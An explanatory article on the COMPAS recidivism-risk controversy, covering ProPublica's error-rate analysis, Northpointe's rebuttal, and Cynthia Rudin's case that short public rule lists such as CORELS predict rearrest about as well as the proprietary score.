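# Cynthia Rudin's case for interpretable models in place of COMPAS

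## COMPAS, the ProPublica investigation and the sides in the dispute

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial questionnaire and set of risk scores that courts, jails, prisons and probation offices in the United States use to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, which has traded as equivant since 2017, keeps part of the formula secret. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders about twice as often as white defendants. Much of the academic literature on fairness in algorithms grew out of the argument that followed. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that the problem is instead the secrecy, because a few public rules would predict reoffending about as well.

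### How COMPAS arrives at a score

The full questionnaire has 137 items. According to the US Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Tool Profile*, the tool dates from 2004 and an assessment takes about an hour, including an interview. The items cover criminal history and the current charge, as well as family, friends, work, schooling, living situation, recreation and personality. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that defendants answer some of the items and the rest come from criminal records. One question asks how hard the person finds it to get a job above minimum wage. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) single it out in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* because it looks to them like a direct proxy for social class.

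Most answers to the COMPAS questionnaire are not used to calculate the risk score. Severson (2026), in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, counts 43 scales in the core product. Some are used for prediction, and others identify needs that a case manager might address, such as drug treatment. Northpointe insists on this distinction, and in a 2018 statement under the name equivant, *Official Response to Science Advances*, it complained that researchers had credited its risk model with 137 inputs when it has six.

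Several of those inputs are themselves composites. The software first combines questionnaire items into subscales, and then adds the subscales to two age variables, each with its own weight. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the violent recidivism score in roughly this form:

raw score = −(w₁ × age) − (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × vocation and education) + (w₅ × history of noncompliance)

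Being older or having a later first arrest lowers the violent score, and everything else raises it. Rudin and her co-authors count nine items in the history of violence subscale, twelve in vocation and education and five in noncompliance, so the violent score depends on at most 26 of the 137 items. The general recidivism score replaces the violence and noncompliance subscales with criminal involvement and substance abuse. Northpointe publishes which items each subscale uses, but not the weights.

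The raw score can take any value, and the software converts it into a whole number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the scores of a local population. A 7 is therefore a rank, not a probability, and the same raw score can become a different number if the comparison group changes. Scores of 1 to 4 are usually labeled "low," 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high," though Severson notes that the cut-offs can vary between jurisdictions.

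### Where agencies use it

Northpointe sells its software for nearly every stage of a criminal case. The web page for equivant's *Practitioner’s Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019) lists pretrial, jail, probation, prison, parole and community corrections.

Wisconsin corrections staff completed 29,181 COMPAS assessments in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, and the state spent about $1.16 million on the Northpointe software, according to the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report* (2025). The risk level, which in Wisconsin refers to the next three years in the community, helps determine which programs a prisoner enters and how soon. After release, it also guides how closely an agent supervises the person and how the agent responds to a violation.

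The jail in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, uses COMPAS to set prisoners' security levels. Classification staff run it within 72 hours of admission and may override the result for any of 14 listed reasons, which they did in about 4.8 percent of cases. Severson's January 2026 draft study tests whether the tool predicts misconduct inside the jail. Its results are of little help in judging how well COMPAS predicts new arrests after release, the outcome at issue in the dispute with ProPublica.

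### What ProPublica counted

ProPublica chose Broward County, Florida, because it is a large jurisdiction that uses COMPAS in pretrial release decisions and Florida has strong open-records laws. The reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the sheriff's office had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They then matched these people to county criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75 percent of the matches were wrong.

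The reporters defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years, the period that Northpointe's guide uses. They left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They grouped the medium and high labels as "higher risk" because the guide describes both as drawing more interest from supervision agencies. To compare errors, they used the 7,214 people with two years of follow-up, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 were white.

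| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, scored low | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, scored higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, scored low | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, scored higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |

The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom COMPAS had marked as higher risk. It was 45 percent for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23 percent for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom COMPAS had marked as low risk. It was higher for white defendants, at 48 percent (461 of 966), than for Black defendants, at 28 percent (532 of 1,901).

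ProPublica also ran a regression and said it showed a racial gap in scores even after adjusting for age, sex and criminal record. Rudin disputes this finding.

The counts should be treated with some caution because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important processing mistake in the data sets that ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years. Many later researchers have used the same files.

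### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe answered in 2016 with a 37-page critique, which mainly argued that ProPublica had used the wrong denominator. Among defendants whom COMPAS marked as higher risk, 63 percent of Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59 percent of white defendants (505 of 854) were later arrested again. By this measure, which statisticians call positive predictive value, the label means about the same thing for both groups. The argument for using it is that a judge deciding on release knows the label but not who will reoffend.

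Both sets of percentages come from the same table, and both are correct. They can differ so much because 51 percent of the Black defendants were arrested again, compared with 39 percent of the white defendants. Northpointe accused ProPublica of neglecting this difference in rearrest rates.

In its published answer, ProPublica cited the likelihood ratio, a statistic meant to be independent of each group's starting rate of reoffending. It divides the share of reoffenders marked higher risk by the share of non-reoffenders marked higher risk, and it comes to 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica wrongly concluded from this that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. By its own figures, 59 percent of white defendants marked higher risk reoffended, compared with 63 percent of Black defendants. The likelihood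 ratio is the factor by which the label multiplies a person's odds of a new arrest. Those odds rise from 0.65 to 1.45 for white defendants and from 1.06 to 1.70 for Black defendants. The label raises the odds by a larger factor for white defendants, which is a real difference in how the score works, but a narrower one than ProPublica described.

Northpointe also objected that combining the medium and high labels had inflated the false positive rates, but ProPublica had the stronger argument on this point. When it counted only the high label, the racial gap grew. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be labeled high risk.

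Some criminologists sided with the company on bias. Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp argued in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and had failed to show that COMPAS itself was racially biased.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin designs machine-learning methods that produce models short enough for a person to read. One of them, CORELS, searches for the best short list of if-then rules for a data set. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019), she traces her interest in such models to a project on electrical failures in New York City. Competing algorithms in that project differed by at most 1 percent, and the larger gains came from understanding the results well enough to repair the data.

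Rudin uses "black box" both for a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, such as a deep neural network, and for a function that its owner keeps proprietary, however simple it is. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) wrote that "COMPAS is a black box because it is proprietary" in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, their reply to commentators on the earlier paper. By then, Northpointe had described the model as logistic regression on a small number of transformed variables. Logistic regression is a standard method that turns a weighted sum into a probability, and Rudin counts it among the simple methods. If the company's description is right, COMPAS would probably be interpretable as soon as Northpointe published it.

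Her argument against using such a score rests on three premises. The first is that simple models usually predict about as well as complicated ones when data come as a table of meaningful variables, such as age and number of prior offenses. She reports that a three-rule CORELS model matches COMPAS in predicting reoffending. Rudin allows that there might be a field in which a high-stakes decision requires a black box, but says she has not met one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

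The second premise is that explaining a black box afterwards cannot make up for its opacity. A post-hoc explanation is a separate, simpler model that imitates the black box. If it did so perfectly, the original would be unnecessary. So it must be wrong in some cases, and people who receive an explanation cannot tell whether theirs is one of them. It can also match the original's predictions while using different variables, such as race where the original used age and criminal record. Rudin thinks ProPublica's regression made this mistake.

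The third is that secrecy itself does harm. The people scored cannot check the calculation. Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1 percent of entries on a form with more than 130 of them, over half of all forms will contain an error. Many of these errors would affect only the need scales. The violent score uses at most 26 items, but the same error rate would still put a mistake in those items on about 23 percent of forms, assuming that the errors are independent. Secrecy also makes judges' work harder, because they have to weigh the score against facts it leaves out. Rudin writes that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime and that many judges may not know this. In Duke Today's *Opening the Lid on Criminal Sentencing Software* (2017), she described the prisoner's position: "You're in prison and you don't know why and you can't argue."

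Rudin concludes that public models should replace secret ones in decisions of this kind. Her argument depends mostly on the premise about accuracy. If COMPAS predicted much better than any public model, a court would have to weigh the harm of secrecy against the crimes and needless detentions that the better score prevented. Otherwise, the court would have only the company's commercial interest to weigh against that harm.

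### The rival positions

Northpointe presents COMPAS as a family of instruments grounded in criminological theory, each with its own purpose. Its product page, equivant's *Risk Needs Assessments*, describes COMPAS as "nationally validated." The company has never claimed that the score should decide a case alone, and Northpointe (2012) described COMPAS as support for decisions, to be used alongside professional judgment. Company researchers Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza responded to Rudin on the issue of secrecy in 2020, saying that every agency using the tool already has full access to its variables, logic and scoring. Rudin and her co-authors answered that "the agency" does not include the person being scored, and cited *Loomis*, a Wisconsin case in which a defendant challenged the use of a proprietary score at sentencing. They also welcomed what they took to be the company's effort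 to make the model public under a patent. Severson's 2026 study still describes the weights as proprietary.

ProPublica considers COMPAS unjust because its mistakes fall more heavily on Black defendants. Among defendants who will not reoffend, Black defendants are nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled higher risk, and they are harmed by this even though the label is similarly reliable for both groups. Publishing the formula would not by itself answer this complaint, since a fully public score could produce the same imbalance.

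Alexandra Chouldechova, a researcher on algorithmic fairness, accepts much of Rudin's case in her 2020 response, *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*. She agrees that transparency is in many ways fundamentally important, but argues that a simple public formula does not settle whether a tool is fair or fit for its purpose, because "algorithms do not do very much." They inform decisions that people make. A judge considers the risk of reoffending along with other factors, and no equation sets out how the judge combines them, so even someone who knew every weight in COMPAS would not know how much a score had counted in a given case.

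## Do three simple rules predict reoffending as well as COMPAS?

On ProPublica's data from Broward County, a list of three if-then rules predicts new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2018), which Rudin co-wrote, reports this result. The evidence that the two are about equally accurate is strong for yes-or-no predictions in that county. It is less clear whether they are equally good at ranking people by risk, or whether the result holds when a model is used far from where its data came from.

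### The rule list

The paper prints this list as an example of what CORELS produces:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has 2 or 3 prior offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than 3 prior offenses, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The last line is the default, so the list is counted as three rules, not four. A man of 19 with a clean record meets the first condition, so the list predicts an arrest without using his record. A man of 40 with three priors meets none of the conditions, so the list predicts no arrest. With one more prior, it would predict an arrest.

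If two women have three priors each and one is 19 and the other 22, the list predicts an arrest only for the older one, because the first rule applies only to men and the second starts at age 21. This difference is hard to justify, but anyone who reads the list can see it and object.

### How CORELS finds the best list

Angelino and her co-authors began with the 6,907 people in ProPublica's two-year file who had complete records. They described each person with 13 yes-or-no features and used software to combine up to two features into a condition, which gave about 122 candidate conditions. A rule list is an ordered selection of these conditions. Each condition in the list predicts whichever outcome is more common among the people it applies to.

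CORELS gives every list a score, and lower is better:

score = share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

The penalty for each rule, λ, is 0.005, so an extra rule has to reduce the error by more than half a percentage point, or about 31 people in a training set of 6,217. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and gets 33.5 percent of people wrong. Its score is 0.335 + 0.015 = 0.350. A fourth rule that cuts the error to 33.2 percent would bring the score to 0.332 + 0.020 = 0.352, which is higher, so CORELS rejects it.

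Scoring every possible list would take far too long, so the algorithm builds lists from the top down and abandons bad beginnings. The first rule that applies to a person settles the prediction, so later rules can't correct its mistakes. The share of people a partial list misclassifies, plus the penalty for its rules, is therefore a lower bound on the score of every list that starts the same way. If two opening rules already misclassify 34.1 percent of all the people in the data, the bound is 0.341 + 0.010 = 0.351. The best score so far is 0.350, so CORELS drops that beginning and all its extensions. If the two rules misclassify 33.7 percent, the bound is only 0.347, but any extension needs at least one more rule and would score at least 0.352, so CORELS drops those extensions too.

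Two further shortcuts make the search practical. Reordering the conditions in a partial list doesn't change which people are left for later rules, so CORELS keeps only the order with the lowest bound. It also looks for people with identical features but different outcomes. Any list must get some of them wrong, and counting these errors early raises the bound. The second shortcut mattered most on the Broward data. Without it, the search took more than 180 times as long and ran out of memory before finishing.

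CORELS stops searching once it has scored or ruled out every possible list, which its developers call a certificate of optimality. On the Broward data, it typically found the best list within a second or so and needed about a minute to prove that no other list was better. Its developers estimate that checking every list of up to ten rules one by one would take 21 million years.

The certificate covers only the training data, the candidate conditions and the chosen λ. A rule about employment, or one with different age bands, could do better, but it was outside the set CORELS searched. The proof also doesn't show that the best list for people assessed in 2013 and 2014 will work on anyone else. Showing that required a test on people who were not in the training data.

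### The test against COMPAS

The comparison used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts, fits a rule list on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats until each part has been the test set. A COMPAS score of 5 or above counted as a prediction of arrest. The CORELS lists were right 66.5 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points across the ten tests. COMPAS was right 66.0 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The gap amounts to three or four people in a test group of 692. Eight other methods, including random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, showed no statistically significant difference in accuracy.

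The ten lists tested for these figures differ slightly from the printed one. They used an age band of 21 to 22 in the second rule, and three of them added a fourth rule for people aged 23 to 25. When CORELS was limited to age and prior offenses, it found an even shorter list, the same one in all ten rounds. This list predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three prior offenses and for anyone under 25 with two or three. Its accuracy was again comparable to that of COMPAS. Rudin later described the three-rule list as using only age and past crimes. That is true of the shorter list, but the first rule in the list she printed depends on sex.

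The CORELS lists also reproduced the racial gaps in error rates that ProPublica had found in COMPAS, at about the same size.

COMPAS and CORELS are both right about 66 percent of the time. That is about 12 points better than predicting "no arrest" for everyone, since about 54 percent of the people in the file had no new charge. The tie may reflect the weakness of COMPAS more than the strength of three rules. Either explanation counts against paying for a secret score, but if COMPAS is weak, matching it gives a court little reason to rely on the rule list instead. Angelino and colleagues do not recommend that anyone adopt these particular lists, and they concede that current justice data do not support highly accurate predictions.

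Problems in the data affect the measured accuracy of both the three rules and COMPAS. A new charge depends on where police look as well as on what people do, so a prediction of "no arrest" counts as correct when someone reoffends without being caught. The test also used records from ProPublica's two-year files, which contain the processing mistake Barenstein found. Correcting it could change both accuracy figures.

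Other data sets show a similar pattern. In *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015, published in 2017), Zeng, Ustun and Rudin built scoring systems that a person can calculate by adding a few small numbers. They found these systems were often as accurate as the most powerful black-box methods. They used data on people leaving prison and did not test COMPAS. Angelino and her co-authors cite Tollenaar and van der Heijden (2013) for the same finding.

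### Dressel and Farid's amateurs

Dressel and Farid (2018) tested whether COMPAS could beat ordinary people. They recruited 400 participants online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of Broward defendants, giving sex, age, current charge and numbers of adult and juvenile offenses. The participants guessed correctly 62 percent of the time on average, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also fitted a simple linear formula to age and prior convictions, and it was about as accurate as COMPAS.

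Northpointe, writing as equivant, suspected that the two-variable formula had been built and tested on the same data, which can make a formula look more accurate than it is. This is not a strong objection to a formula with two variables fitted to thousands of cases, and the two-variable CORELS list kept its accuracy on people whose data had not been used to build it. The company's request for a test on an independent sample was more reasonable, since all of these people came from one county. Northpointe also argued that the tie favored COMPAS, because the result confirmed that the tool meets the accepted standard for risk assessments, an AUC of 0.70. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not, so random scores would give 0.50.

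Holsinger, Lowenkamp and six other researchers and criminal justice officials, none with ties to the company, were also unconvinced. In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, they pointed out that the participants saw only facts known to predict crime, learned after every guess whether they had been right, and could earn a $5 bonus for accuracy above 65 percent. A judge has to pick out the relevant facts from a thick file and rarely learns what happened afterwards. Even with these advantages, the participants did slightly but significantly worse than COMPAS. The eight also defended longer questionnaires, because a probation officer can try to help with a drug problem or unemployment but can't change someone's age or criminal record. That supports assessing people's needs, but it does little to defend the secret risk formula, which leaves most of those factors out.

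Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested these objections with 645 new participants. Under conditions close to the original study's, they got nearly the same result. People were right 64 percent of the time and COMPAS 65 percent. They then asked participants to predict violent crime in the same county, where only 11 percent of people were rearrested for it. Without feedback, participants were right 60 percent of the time and COMPAS 89 percent.

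So untrained people match COMPAS only under favorable conditions, but Rudin's case does not depend on their accuracy. Lin and her co-authors also fitted a logistic regression to the same five facts that participants saw. This published formula was right 68 percent of the time on general reoffending and 89 percent on violent reoffending, and did at least as well as COMPAS on both.

### Ranking people by risk

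The 89 percent figure is less impressive than it looks, because predicting that nobody will commit a violent crime is also right 89 percent of the time. Accuracy at a single cut-off can also hide differences in how well tools rank people by risk. The CORELS test treated COMPAS scores of 5 and 10 as the same prediction, although an agency with room for only a few people in a supervision program would care about the difference. Using data from a different risk tool, Lin and her co-authors found that adding ten facts about matters such as work and drug use barely changed their model's yes-or-no accuracy but improved its ranking. COMPAS's extra items could improve its ranking in the same way.

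Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, compared models by AUC. Rudin was again a co-author. They used 1,954 people from Broward County and about 250,000 records from Kentucky, where they had no COMPAS scores. These are the results for any reoffending within two years:

| Model | What it is | Broward AUC | Kentucky AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
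| Logistic regression | Weighted sum, possibly of many features | 0.670 | 0.745 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | Sum of one curve per feature, plus a few pairs | 0.664 | 0.751 |
| XGBoost | Black box of many combined decision trees | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| COMPAS | Proprietary score | 0.631 | not tested |
| RiskSLIM | Short table of whole-number points | 0.624 | 0.708 |
| CART | Single decision tree | 0.613 | 0.746 |
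| Arnold Public Safety Assessment | Public point score already in use | 0.605 | 0.711 |

RiskSLIM is the model most similar to the CORELS list. Its Broward version gives one point for being 31 or younger, one for four or more prior misdemeanor charges and one for any charge in the last three years. Totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3 correspond to risks of 12, 27, 50 and 73 percent. The model ranks people almost as well as COMPAS, and the difference could easily be due to chance, since the Broward results varied by 0.02 to 0.03 from one test group to another.

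The public models that did better than COMPAS are longer than three rules. An Explainable Boosting Machine may need a chart for every feature, and a defendant could not work out a score from it by hand. The ranking evidence therefore supports the claim that a public model can match or beat COMPAS, but it supports at most a tie for a model with three rules.

COMPAS also scored well below the 0.70 that Northpointe cited. But Wang and colleagues could include only people whose Arnold score they could calculate, about a sixth of those Broward assessed before trial, and COMPAS may do better on the rest.

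### The advantage of local data

The comparison favored the simple models in one respect. CORELS derived its rules from data on some Broward County defendants and was tested on others. Northpointe did not fit COMPAS to the county and appears to have developed the scores for people on parole, while Broward used them before trial.

Wang and her co-authors trained nine kinds of model on Kentucky data, using only features recorded in both Kentucky and Broward, and tested them on Broward data. The AUCs ran from 0.568 to 0.619, all below COMPAS's 0.631. When trained on Broward data instead, the same methods reached 0.622 to 0.670. AUCs fell even more when models trained on Broward data were used in Kentucky.

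The test put the Kentucky models at somewhat of a disadvantage. The Kentucky records lacked age at first offense and juvenile charges, and the models were trained to predict charges that ended in conviction but tested in Broward on any charge. Still, the two places do seem to differ, since nearly all the RiskSLIM tables for Broward used age and none of those for Kentucky did.

The authors conclude that each place should train its own model and update it. CORELS needs only about a minute to train a model, but a county must first have several years of reliable records, and the authors accept that many counties lack the resources. They suggest that states do the work instead. A small county that copied the Broward list could get worse predictions than it would from COMPAS.

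### Is there a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity?

Rudin believes the Broward result is typical, and in 2019 she called it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) narrows the claim to tables of data with noisy outcomes, such as arrests, where two people with the same recorded features can end up differently. She accepts that very complicated neural networks dominate on problems without this noise, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph.

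Her explanation uses the Rashomon set, a term that comes from the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 remark that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. If L* is the lowest error that any model of a given kind achieves, the Rashomon set contains every model of that kind whose error is at most L* + ε, for some small ε. The argument runs roughly as follows. Noise makes complicated models do worse on new data, because they partly learn accidents of the sample. Analysts therefore limit themselves to simpler kinds of model, and a larger share of those are about equally good. A large Rashomon set contains whole neighborhoods of similar functions, and such a neighborhood is likely to include a simple function, because simple functions can often approximate complicated ones.

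The argument is weakest at the word "often," because it holds only when there is enough noise and the class of simple models is flexible enough to come close to the complicated one. It also doesn't establish how simple the model can be. Rudin's standard is a model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, and she considers ordinary linear models too crude for predicting reoffending, because risk falls with age and then levels off.

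The Kentucky results fit this looser standard better than they fit a list of three rules. XGBoost beat the best interpretable model on all twelve prediction tasks there, by 0.4 to 1.5 points of AUC. On general reoffending within two years, it would rank about 8 more pairs of people correctly out of every 1,000 than the Explainable Boosting Machine, and about 51 more than the RiskSLIM table. The first gap is probably too small to justify using a black box in court. The second is a real loss in predictive performance from extreme simplicity, and a sample the size of Broward's might be too small to reveal it.

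Rudin also argues that older comparisons underrated simple models because they used CART, which builds a decision tree one split at a time and never checks whether a different tree would be better overall. Newer algorithms can find the best small trees in seconds or minutes, and can list all the good ones. In Broward, though, CART was about as accurate as CORELS in the yes-or-no test. The better search mainly provided a short list of rules and a proof that no better list existed among the candidates.

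She goes further, writing that complicated neural networks have not "made a dent" in noisy problems "because they can't." Her 2025 paper offers theory and earlier results as support, but no new experiments. Neural networks pretrained specifically for tabular data have appeared since the Kentucky study, and a fair test of her claim would compare them with the best interpretable models on criminal records.

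*Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) agrees with Rudin that interpretable models can be highly accurate on tabular data, and proposes choosing among equally accurate ones on other grounds, such as privacy. But *VAR* (2025), which reviews research on Rashomon sets, notes that models in the same set can differ in their predictions. The two CORELS lists for Broward, for example, have about the same overall accuracy, but the three-rule list predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record and the shorter list does not.

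## Can outsiders tell how a secret score treats race?

Outsiders can tell only in part how a secret score treats race. Rudin and colleagues used public records to work out roughly how COMPAS uses age, and their result suggests that ProPublica's regression on race controlled for age badly. They did not show that the racial gap disappears once age is handled properly, and they lacked the questionnaire answers most likely to stand in for race.

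The 2020 paper does not list race among the inputs to the risk scores. The dispute is over whether Black defendants get higher scores than white defendants of the same age and criminal record, for instance because the formula counts unemployment.

### Why an accurate imitation can mislead

Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations partly because a model that imitates a score can match its predictions while using different inputs. Suppose a score uses only age and prior arrests, and Black defendants in the county tend to be younger and to have longer records. A model that uses race could reproduce many of the scores, but its explanation, that a person is high risk because he is Black, would be false even when its prediction matched. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

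This is a strong argument against using an imitation to learn what a formula computes. It is weaker when the question is how scores differ between groups, because a summary can show that accurately without copying the formula. Rudin treats ProPublica's regression as a failed explanation, but ProPublica described it as a test of racial disparities after controlling for other factors. That is closer to a summary, though its reliability depends on its controls.

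### ProPublica's regression

The regression estimated the odds that COMPAS would label a person medium or high risk instead of low. For the general score it used 6,172 defendants, and for the violent score 4,020. It sorted people into three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. These are the main coefficients, each of which adds to the logarithm of the odds of a higher label:

| Variable | General score | Violent score |
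|---|---|---|
| Black, compared with white | 0.477 | 0.659 |
| Under 25, compared with 25 to 45 | 1.308 | 3.146 |
| Over 45, compared with 25 to 45 | −1.356 | −1.742 |
| Each prior offense | 0.269 | 0.138 |
| Misdemeanor charge, compared with felony | −0.311 | −0.164 |
| Female | 0.221 | −0.729 |
| Reoffended within two years | 0.686 | 0.934 |

For a man between 25 and 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offenses and is not arrested again, the general model gives a 17.9 percent chance of a higher label if he is white and 25.9 percent if he is Black. The second chance is 1.45 times the first, which matches ProPublica's statement that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score. But the ratio depends on the person. If he has five prior offenses, the chances are 45 and 57 percent, so the Black defendant is about 26 percent more likely to get the higher label.

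Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp objected to the last row of the table. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, they complained that ProPublica had used later arrests to predict an earlier score, and suspected the reporters of confusing their variables. Rudin and colleagues likewise note that nobody has this information when COMPAS calculates a score. The regression is therefore a poor description of the formula. But including later arrests makes it possible to test whether Black defendants got higher scores than white defendants who had the same outcome, which is close to what ProPublica tested by comparing error rates.

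The three criminologists preferred to reverse the regression and predict arrests from the score, using data on 5,278 Black and white defendants. With only age, sex and race in the model, Black defendants had 1.45 times white defendants' odds of a new arrest. When they added the COMPAS score, the ratio fell to 1.09 and was no longer statistically significant. A given score therefore meant roughly the same chance of arrest for both groups.

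This is good evidence that COMPAS did not overstate Black defendants' chances of arrest relative to white defendants'. But it reveals little about how the formula calculates a score. A formula that used race openly could pass the same test if race helped predict arrests.

ProPublica also published pairs of defendants with similar records and very different scores. In one pair, a white defendant with three drunk-driving offenses and a battery scored 1, while a Black defendant with two misdemeanors scored 6. Rudin and colleagues called the pairs cherry-picked. They looked up the white defendant in the county clerk's database and found only two drunk-driving cases, both from the same day and possibly from a single arrest.

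The correction makes that pair less striking, but his score still looks low next to the other defendant's. A more serious problem is that two people with similar records can differ in age, work and schooling, which all affect the score. Comparing a pair like this therefore can't show that race caused the difference in their scores.

### Reconstructing the effect of age

The public data lacked many of the formula's inputs, so an ordinary regression was unlikely to recover it. If younger defendants are more often out of work, for example, a regression without the employment answers will attribute some of the effect of unemployment to age. Rudin and her co-authors looked instead for people whose missing answers probably added nothing to their scores.

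They began with the formula in Northpointe's guide, in which both age variables lower the raw score and every subscale raises it. Consider a person who has just been arrested for the first time and has the lowest possible value on every subscale. Age and age at first arrest are the same number, and the subscales contribute nothing, so the formula reduces to:

lowest raw score = −(w₁ + w₂) × age

If the COMPAS guide is right, the lowest raw score at any age should belong to someone first arrested at that age who has no points on any subscale, because an earlier first arrest or any subscale points would raise the score. A plot of everyone's raw score against age should therefore have a straight lower edge that falls by w₁ + w₂ points a year, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights on age and age at first arrest.

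The method works only if the data contain at least one such person at most ages. Rudin and colleagues could check this fully for criminal involvement, because they had all four items. They had eight of nine items for history of violence and three of five for noncompliance. On those items, they found suitable people at most ages. They had none of the 12 items on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse.

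They offer indirect evidence that these missing items added nothing to the lowest scores at each age. At many ages, several people (in one case seven) had exactly the same lowest score. That would be a strange coincidence if their unseen answers had raised their scores by different amounts.

The lower edge is curved. For the general score, it falls by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.033 from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 after that. The violent score's lower edge falls much faster among the youngest, by 0.205 points a year up to about age 22, but by only 0.026 a year after 48. The fits use 100 people for the general score and 92 for the violent score, after fewer than ten apparent age errors were removed from each.

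A curve could also appear because the data include more young people, since a larger group is likely to contain more extreme scores. The authors tested this by sampling at most 150 people of each age, and got nearly the same curve. Their evidence that COMPAS does not treat age as the guide describes is fairly convincing, although only Northpointe can confirm the curve's exact shape.

### How an age gap can look like a racial gap

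In the Broward data, the median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. Both ages fall in ProPublica's middle band, so its regression treats them as the same. The fitted curve for the general score does not:

- At 27: −(0.056 × 27) − 0.181 = −1.693
- At 33: −(0.056 × 33) − 0.181 = −2.029

The younger person's raw score is about 0.34 points higher because of age alone. Black defendants in the data are younger on average, so part of this age effect can appear as an effect of race in a regression that uses broad age bands.

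The calculation is only an illustration, not an estimate of ProPublica's error. The medians describe everyone assessed, and the age gap may be smaller among people aged 25 to 45. In addition, ProPublica's regression predicted the risk label rather than the raw score.

The problem would remain even if COMPAS subtracted the same amount for every year of age instead of following a curve. A 27-year-old would still score higher than an otherwise identical 33-year-old, and the bands would still hide the difference. This weakens the claim by Rudin and colleagues that a transparent model would probably have prevented the mistake. Even the guide's simplified formula counts age in years, and a regression that did the same would have come closer. But with the complete formula, nobody would have needed a regression to find out how COMPAS uses age.

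The natural test is to rerun ProPublica's regression with age entered in years or as a curve, and see how the race coefficient changes. The 2020 paper says that a correct age term "could mitigate" the problem, but does not report this test. The regression in its appendix keeps the three age bands and, on 5,759 observations, gives a race coefficient of 0.521, slightly higher than ProPublica's 0.477. The paper therefore shows that ProPublica controlled poorly for age, but not how much of the racial gap this explains.

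### Is the dependence on race weak?

Rudin and her co-authors took a different route. They subtracted the fitted effect of age from each person's raw score and tried to predict the remainder from age, age at first arrest and the criminal history items they had. They did this with and without race, using four methods. The table gives the root mean square error, roughly the size of a typical miss in raw-score points:

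| Method | General, without race | General, with race | Violent, without race | Violent, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosting | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

The authors saw little difference and concluded that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" after accounting for age and criminal history. But adding race lowered the error in all eight comparisons. The drops are small, and the paper gives no margin of error. The comparisons also use largely the same people, so they are not independent.

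A small drop in this measure can still correspond to a sizable gap between groups. If two groups of equal size have scores that differ by d points for reasons the other variables do not capture, ignoring the groups adds d²/4 to the average squared error. For boosting on the general score, the squared error falls from 0.521² to 0.506², a difference of about 0.015, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.25 points. On the fitted age curve, that is the effect of being four or five years younger. The calculation is rough because it treats race as two equal groups and assumes that race is unrelated to the other variables.

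Such a gap would not prove that the formula penalizes defendants for being Black. Race could be a proxy for the 22 missing items on work, education and substance abuse. The 2020 paper suggests that missing information plays a large part, because the criminal history items explained surprisingly little of the remainder. For the general score, the authors found no clear relationship with prior charges. The violent score had a clear lower edge when plotted against history of violence, but removing that effect made little difference to the authors' predictions.

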